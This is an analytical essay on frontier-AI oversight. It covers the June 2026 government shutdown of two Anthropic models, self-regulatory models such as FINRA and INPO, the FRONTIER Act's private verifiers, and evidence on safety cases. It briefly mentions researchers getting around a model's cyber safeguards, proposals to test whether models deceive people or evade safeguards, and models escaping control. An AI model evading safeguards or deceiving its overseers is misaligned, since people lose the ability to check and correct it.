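Critics of political control often cite what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June it released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

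At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details of the danger and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws.

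The government had reason to worry about a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible. On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for and addressing security risks.

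The order's legal basis was unusual. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that its published opinions said remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order or explained why it applied to only one company.

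The choice of company made people suspicious. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by the AI news site Transformer, argued that it was hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety or punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) pointed out that the threat of another shutdown could hinder the sale, which gave the company a reason to agree to the government's wishes.

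The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, but in this episode it blocked one of the country's most advanced models, which does not fit the usual story about promoters. Trump had recently cancelled an order on reviewing AI models an hour before he was due to sign it, because it might slow innovation, according to the policy site Tech Policy Press. A version that relied on voluntary cooperation followed on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. The government's unpredictability was a greater danger to companies and the public than consistent favouritism towards the industry. The legal site Lawfare had already complained that the White House had no reliable process for settling disputes about frontier AI.

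Many critics therefore want more formal regulation. ControlAI's Connor Leahy told Axios that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for a technically capable agency. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to every developer. These are reasonable replies, because no AI agency existed to make the decision, and a law with published criteria would have given Anthropic something to argue from. But after *Slaughter*, a president could direct such an agency too, and its formal powers might be harder to challenge than a strained reading of export law.

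### What this would mean for AI

The objections to a separate agency support different remedies. If duplication is the main problem, Congress should give the decision to one existing body. Anthropic said it had dealt with at least four civilian offices and departments, as well as the national security agencies, in the ten weeks before the controls ended. But if political control is the main problem, Congress should avoid having a single decision-maker, and it would be safer to leave some power with the states and the courts.

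Too much caution would be a greater danger for AI than for nuclear power if the regulator had to approve each model. Even the NRC's new 18-month limit is longer than many models stay current. A writer at AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that drug-style approval is a poor fit for AI because a drug has fixed chemical properties, while a language model can behave in unexpected ways across an almost unlimited range of uses. An official who had to be sure a model was safe might therefore never approve one. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to rely on the developer's own assurance that a model is safe.

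Congress could require the regulator to weigh a model's benefits and decide within a set time, but it would then have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting confusing applications, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a model by doing nothing. Toner would avoid part of this problem by having outsiders assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of focusing on release, when commercial pressure is greatest.

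To limit political control, the law could state what evidence justifies blocking a model, require the agency to publish its reasons where security allows, and let the company appeal quickly to a court. The June order would probably have failed the first two requirements. Requiring four votes on a five-member commission to block a release would be more awkward. It would prevent the president's party from stopping a rival's product alone, but it would also let two reluctant commissioners keep a dangerous model on the market.

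## The case for industry-funded and private overseers

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A new government agency would have to hire some of them at government salaries or rely on what they told it. Advocates of private oversight want the industry to pay for testing and supply much of the expertise, while the government supervises. American stockbrokers and nuclear operators already work under similar arrangements, and aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification of new planes on the government's behalf.

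### Wall Street's self-regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. A firm that wants to deal with the public must normally join, pay FINRA's fees and obey its rules. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Its authority comes from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules and hears appeals against its punishments. Congress created the model in 1938, when the SEC could not watch thousands of small dealers by itself.

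An article in Lawfare argues that AI companies already have part of such a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members, includes every major developer except xAI. But companies join voluntarily, and the forum has no legal powers and no government supervisor.

FINRA's record is mixed. Inspectors from FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's firm without discovering one of the largest frauds in history. Madoff, who had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority over. A committee of FINRA's own board still concluded that its examiners had missed warning signs.

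### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants visits each plant for around two weeks. The team grades the plant, and the companies' chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium, because an insurer that the companies own jointly takes the grades into account.

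A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and about once in 1990. The NRC also tightened its rules in that decade, so INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the managers for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its management had to change, and the company's two most senior executives left the following year. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought much of its influence depended on the NRC's backing.

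Rees's title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. AI developers might feel the same way about a catastrophe, but they have more to gain from each other's smaller failures. When Anthropic had to disable two models in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI. Peer inspection would also be harder because AI developers compete for customers. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had their own territories, so a company could let another's engineer visit its reactor without risking its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a competitor's unreleased model.

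The oil industry's version of INPO is weaker. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted the industry to create a safety institute independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby. Instead, the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within that lobby in 2011. The center accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems, and it collects accident data from its members. But a company can drill without joining, and the center has no equivalent of INPO's grades or their link to insurance premiums. The industry had a motive to create something stronger, since the government had just halted every company's deepwater drilling because of BP's blowout.

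### A standards body for AI

The best-known proposal to copy FINRA came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to establish a standards body under federal oversight. Most of its money would probably come from the industry, because it would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

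The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

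The body Demis Hassabis proposed would have a board with a majority of independent members, and he hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also want outsiders to test frontier models before release and want a body that can limit access to dangerous ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would model that body on the government's aviation regulator instead of FINRA.

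Hassabis does not say who would decide that the voluntary tests had worked well enough to become compulsory. While the tests are voluntary, a company with a worrying model could decline to submit it for testing. Once they are compulsory, a company might try to keep its scores just below the threshold, although Hassabis expects the prestige of the frontier label to attract developers.

Government supervision might also be too slow for quarterly updates. The SEC, for example, can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body might therefore need a government agency to confirm its refusal to pass an AI model. The president may be able to dismiss the heads of that agency, so private testing would leave the most important decisions under political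 control.

The Trump administration soon considered a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting standards. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or which tests it would use. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor, since it has little experience of viruses or hacking tools, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

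Compulsory testing would have been a change in policy. The law firm Akin's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, notes that President Trump's order of 2 June expressly rejected mandatory licensing and reduced the government's early access to certain models to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts. Officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body over the summer, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It is unclear whether the White House has revived it.

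### Competing private assessors

Other advocates want several private overseers instead of one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". The government would choose a level of safety and license private regulators that could deliver it. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. In these bills, the overseers are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

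LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises private oversight but summarises the case for it: private assessors would be closer to the technology than legislators or agencies, and competition would push them to keep their methods up to date. But competition could also push them to go easy on their customers, so much depends on how strictly the government licenses them.

States have started to try the idea. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Their approval would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

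There may be too few developers to support a real market for private assessors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed a plan that relied on such assessors. It pointed out that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors built from scratch.

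### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal plan for IVOs is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its size, and each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers above it in this table:

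| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Register; publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an annual auditor |
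| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire an IVO |

A new under secretary for AI security would run the system from the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI and promotes American AI exports. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the thresholds specify, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

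The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frontier AI frameworks, but developers would choose their own risk thresholds. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but a company can fully follow a weak framework. The IVO would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, including for models that the company used only internally.

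An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not have awkward findings removed before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO later learned that a favourable report was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would have to give the IVO access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the bill does not require assessors to be based inside the company.

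To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. The under secretary would revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or used obsolete methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, an exception that would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

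A developer could release a model without waiting for approval, unlike an offshore operator with a safety case. An IVO could recommend changes, and the public would see a redacted version of its report within 30 days. If the IVO thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, although the under secretary's regulations might.

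### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge developers against the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

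Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model easily passes the bill's test. A further safeguard would cost $10 million and halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected damage by $500 million. The bill would not require this safeguard, but ALARP would, because the cost is far from grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

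The test counts what the public loses when a regulator blocks a useful model, a loss that critics say safety agencies neglect. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so a company could justify a more dangerous model by making it more useful. The people who benefit may not be the ones who would be harmed. The test is also hard to apply, because developers are practised at forecasting large benefits and nobody can measure a small probability of catastrophe. An assessor who wanted to fail a model would have to argue that a speculative danger outweighed predicted medical advances and billions of dollars in sales.

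### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could act on a preliminary judgement for up to 45 days. Unless there was no time, the secretary would first have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

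A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum fine for other serious breaches, such as failing to hire an IVO, is $1 million a day.

This would be the only legal way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it much harder to issue another order like the June one against Anthropic, which relied on export controls. But the bill would not have let Anthropic challenge an order in court early on, except on constitutional grounds. Judges could not otherwise review a preliminary order until a final one followed, and the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days.

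The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, as Akin noted. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no expiry date. The sponsors present a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "not perfect" and "only the first step".

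Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. The House referred it to two committees the day they introduced it, and neither had acted by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### When companies choose their own assessors

The main objection to the FRONTIER Act and similar plans is that the developer would choose and pay the organisation that judges it. LawAI calls this a key design flaw. Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have the same conflict of interest.

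Until about 1970, investors paid for credit ratings. Moody's then started charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match. This is unusually good evidence because the bonds were identical and the main change was who paid.

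The conflict became more serious when banks began to package home loans into securities. A few large banks supplied much of the business, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before hiring the one they preferred. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The ratings proved too high partly because of how the agencies were paid, and partly because their models relied on data from years when house prices had rarely fallen across the whole country.

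AI assessors would have even fewer customers. If an IVO worked for two of five developers, losing one could cost it half its income. The bill forbids developers from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the under secretary. The bill does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Reputation would also be a weaker restraint. Investors could eventually compare thousands of ratings with actual defaults, whereas an IVO might approve reckless companies for years without a catastrophe.

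The FRONTIER Act does have safeguards that the rating agencies lacked before 2008. The government would approve an IVO's methods in advance and receive its reports directly. The under secretary could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, and could apparently have a different IVO do them. Congress's investigators at the GAO would report each year on whether the assessors were independent. These safeguards would help most if the under secretary had staff who could recognise a poor assessment, but a shortage of such people is one of the main reasons for using private assessors.

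### Changing who pays

The government could assign assessors to developers instead of letting them choose. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced emissions.

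The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the assignment alone contributed. Rechecking was also easy, because another inspector could measure the same chimney. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe as directly, though a second team could repeat many of an IVO's tests. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law ordered only a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

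Another remedy is to change who pays for the standards. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes that only neutral, non-industry money should fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, would carry out the tests. Developers would commit money and access to their models for several years in the same agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

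Nguyen and colleagues doubt that an independent majority on the board is enough. FINRA's public members outnumber those from the industry, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time and change the board's priorities. The proposal to exclude all industry money from standards may, however, be stricter than necessary. Since the Enron accounting scandal, the law has required publicly traded American companies to pay a fee that supports the body that writes accounting standards, so they cannot threaten to withhold the money.

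The government could also write the standards itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the regulator set them using evidence from companies, government experts and independent researchers. The regulator could never lower a standard. This would make it much harder to weaken standards gradually, but it could also keep a bad test in place long after its flaws were widely known.

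LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has a financial reason to assess the developer properly, because it has to pay for the damage if it overlooks a danger, whereas an IVO loses a customer if it is too strict. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Few organisations might be willing to do the work without some protection, but this protection would leave a careless IVO risking little more than its licence.

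Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because no insurer could pay for them. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the insurer is liable for at most $10 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer. Nuclear insurance has a similar limit. American reactor owners must carry about $500 million of cover per site, and a shared industry fund raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage beyond that.

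Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price. The nuclear companies' joint insurer covers damaged equipment and long shutdowns, which happen often enough for INPO's grades to be useful. An AI insurer could probably learn to price data theft and ordinary cyberattacks the same way. But it would have no record of losses from engineered pandemics, so it would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as everyone else.

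## Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

Safety regimes are hard to evaluate because there are few past losses to study, which also makes AI catastrophes hard to insure. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since its safety case rules took effect in 1993, and fewer of its offshore workers die than before. But much else changed over the same period, so the rules may not explain the improvement. Safety cases can also be wrong, as when a British aircraft was judged safe in its safety case and later caught fire, killing everyone on board.

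### The gap between American and European waters

From 2004 to 2009, US offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times the European rate, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so the commission attributed the gap to culture and regulation.

The size of the gap depends on who collected the figures. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* (2011) compared the commission's three sources. Europe was nearly four times safer in the oil producers' data, five times safer in the drilling contractors' data, and eight times safer in the regulators' data, which covered only 2007 to 2009. All three sources show Europe as safer, but they probably count many of the same deaths.

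Part of the gap comes from differences in the installations rather than in regulation. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that installations in the Gulf of Mexico are smaller and more numerous than those in the North Sea, so workers transfer between them far more often and boat traffic is heavier.

The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted, especially those in helicopter crashes. Britain's HSE excludes air travel from its offshore statistics. It counted no deaths in 2009/10, but 17 offshore workers died in travel accidents that year, according to Mondaq's *HSE warns oil and gas industry to improve offshore safety*. If about 28,000 people worked 2,000 hours each, that is 30 deaths per 100 million hours, on a chart from the commission whose scale stops at 8. The Gulf also had fatal crashes, including one in January 2009 that killed eight people, so counting flights might not close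 the gap, and it would make the comparison depend on a few crashes that a platform's safety case could hardly have prevented. Even without flights, a single death in a workforce of this size raises the year's rate by nearly 2 per 100 million hours.

Labour law and working conditions also differ. In Norway, elected safety representatives can stop dangerous work, and unions are strong. In US waters, contractors do at least 80% of the work, according to the National Academies. A survey of Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the blowout found that 46% thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

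The European figures also cover more than one kind of regime. Norway's regulator consents to an operator's plans after examining its management systems, without requiring a British-style safety case. Most of the deaths in these figures come from everyday accidents such as falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, even though an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people during that period. The comparison is fairly good evidence that offshore work was more dangerous in American waters, but weak evidence that safety cases were the reason.

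### Britain's record since 1993

Comparing Britain with its own past avoids some of these problems. According to figures in Hansard (1999), 50 people died in British oil and gas extraction in the seven years to March 1993, or about seven a year, not counting the 167 killed on Piper Alpha. Over the next five years the average was 2.4 a year. The earlier total probably includes 17 deaths in two helicopter crashes, and without them the average before 1993 was just under five.

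Deaths also varied widely before anyone proposed offshore safety cases. Hansard (1992) recorded 14 in 1982 and three in 1986. But the improvement after 1993 has lasted. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counted four deaths in ten years, again excluding flights. Moore's *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025) reported none in 2024.

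Unintended releases of oil and gas are a better measure of the danger of a disaster, since Piper Alpha began with one. HSE classes them as minor, significant or major. The following totals for significant and major releases come from HSE, Offshore Energy's *UK* and OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026):

| Year | Significant and major releases |
|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
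| 2008/09 | 61 |
| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2010/11 | 73 |
| 2012 | 47 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | 19 |

None of the releases in 2024 or 2025 was major, although HSE had not yet validated those figures. Production fell during the period. Measured against production, the rate of all releases was the same in 2021 as in 2012, at 67 for every million barrels of oil and gas produced per day. But 28 of the 91 releases in 2021 counted only because of a European directive introduced after 2012. Without them, the rate would have been about 46. The rate of serious releases fell faster, from about 30 to 12.

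Inspectors have found many offshore platforms in poor condition, even though the law required each one to have an accepted safety case. HSE visited about 40% of platforms over three years and reported in 2007 that nearly 60% of installations fell below the required standard for physical condition, according to Offshore Technology. In 2024, inspectors still rated 30% of the topics they checked as poor or worse, and maintenance was the most common problem. HSE launched another inspection programme because of what it called a "stagnating safety record". HSE found that companies were increasingly willing to tolerate worn or faulty barriers against major accidents, according to HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme*.

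### Looking for the effect of the regulations

In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp tried to estimate the effect statistically. They examined releases per installation from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They regard this as a sign that companies and the regulator were reducing risk as the regime intended.

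However, the study used the passage of time to represent the safety case regime, so anything else that improved steadily, such as gas detectors, would have produced the same result. It had no comparison group without safety cases, and its records of releases began only in 1992. The downward trend also stopped being statistically significant when the model included the oil price.

The estimates for individual years give another reason to doubt that safety cases reduced releases. Releases stayed close to their 1995 level until 2004, then fell to about 40% below it by 2008. Safety cases might take a decade to work, but by then HSE had also set a target of cutting serious releases by 10% a year and begun inspecting the platforms' condition. Those efforts are at least as likely to explain the fall.

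In its 1995 evaluation, HSE added up the companies' own risk predictions from 13 safety cases. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year before the planned improvements to 1.19 after them, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction, and HSE acknowledged that the regulations were probably not the only cause. The starting figure looks high, since between one and five workers were dying each year across the whole industry, which had more than 200 installations. It could still be right, because rare disasters raise the average even if nobody dies in most years. For example, a platform with a 1-in-100 chance each year of an explosion that kills 150 people averages 1.5 deaths a year.

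Counting disasters would take far too long to settle the matter. Suppose that without safety cases Britain would have a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 30 years on average. The chance of avoiding one for the 33 years since 1993 would be:

e^(−33/30) ≈ 0.33

Even if safety cases had no effect, Britain would have had a one-in-three chance of going without a disaster for as long as it has. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 90 years without a disaster. Releases are more frequent than disasters but only weakly related to them. In 2025, a release of 6,890 kilograms of gas counted as minor under HSE's classification, while one of 0.05 kilograms counted as significant, because severity depends on more than the amount released.

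Serious accidents have also happened under safety case regimes. In August 2009, eight months before Deepwater Horizon, the cement in a well at Montara, off Australia, failed, and the well blew out and leaked for more than two months. Australia required safety cases for offshore facilities, but a different authority oversaw well design. In 2012, a well at the Elgin platform in the North Sea leaked gas for about seven weeks. The gas did not ignite, and the crew escaped.

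Expert committees have still tended to favour the approach. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012) recommended goal-based regulation for American drilling, with a limited number of fixed rules, but warned that no regulatory system would make drilling safe by itself. In 2023, the National Academies concluded that rules requiring companies to manage their own risks suited the Gulf of Mexico, where hazards vary from place to place. But they noted that managers find it hard to stay vigilant for years, and that small companies struggle with the cost. These judgements mainly concern how companies respond to rules, and add little to the statistics on accidents.

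### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before the crew could reach Kandahar airfield, killing all 14 people on board.

Fuel had probably escaped during refuelling, or leaked from a pipe joint, and reached a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The danger had built up over twenty years of modifications. The original design put the duct close to fuel pipes. Engineers later added a cooling system that kept the duct hot in flight. They then added equipment for refuelling in the air, which created another way for fuel to escape.

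The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod to find dangers of this kind. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis between 2001 and 2004. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government appointed to review the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009.

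Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% unclassified, including the risk of fire from the hot duct. At a meeting in August 2004, BAE gave the project team the impression that the work was complete and the aircraft was acceptably safe. QinetiQ's representative did not object, although QinetiQ had not properly checked BAE's reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable".

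In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had made saving money a higher priority than airworthiness.

The Nimrod is weaker evidence against a regime like the one in the North Sea, because the project team that commissioned its safety case also accepted it, and no outside regulator had to approve it before the aircraft could fly. However, an independent adviser was supposed to catch the errors and failed. The case also had the hazard list, risk ratings and conclusion expected of a good one, and someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

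### Arguing that a system is dangerous

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and explain away the rest. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so a safety case may repeat the reasoning that went into the design, including its mistakes. She also pointed out that advocates had little evidence that safety cases worked.

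Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. In her method, they start with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each control action could cause harm. It might be missing when needed, happen when it should not, come too early or too late, or last too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for what could cause these problems and change the design. For the Nimrod, an analyst would have started with a fire in flight and searched for every place where fuel could meet a hot surface, rather than relying on the aircraft's record of 30 safe years.

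This is a strong objection to badly run safety cases, but it does not rule out good ones. Someone still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly, and that person needs a reason to think the search for dangers was thorough. An operator could use Leveson's method and put the results in its safety case. The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that a safety case should also record the doubts raised against it and the answer to each. Such a record would have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to overlook, although a team that wanted to finish quickly could still write weak objections and dismiss them.

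Other defenders blame the timing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* attributes "paper safety" to companies doing safety cases badly. A case should grow out of risk management that begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The Nimrod safety case was instead written to justify an old aircraft that the air force had no intention of grounding. Any AI developer would face the same difficulty if it wrote a safety case after finishing a model and announcing a release date.

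Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases could be useful if they were shorter and the people responsible for the aircraft wrote them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, while Clymer and colleagues suggested using both for AI.

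### Staff, trust and secrecy

In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against importing the North Sea model into the United States. She wrote that the model needs a well-staffed regulator that companies and the public can trust, and that American regulators had too little money and expertise. Such regulators might have to accept whatever a company wrote in its safety case.

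Plenty of evidence supported her view of the American regulator. Weaver (2014), in *Offshore Safety in the Wake of the Macondo Disaster*, summarised an official investigation of the Minerals Management Service. The agency's inspectors had recorded 2,298 violations in 2009, but had documented follow-up visits for only 50. Some companies took a request from one agency engineer to another until someone approved it. Weaver thought safety cases could work under a regulator that was, in a Shell executive's phrase, "competent and nimble", but concluded that the new safety bureau was not yet one.

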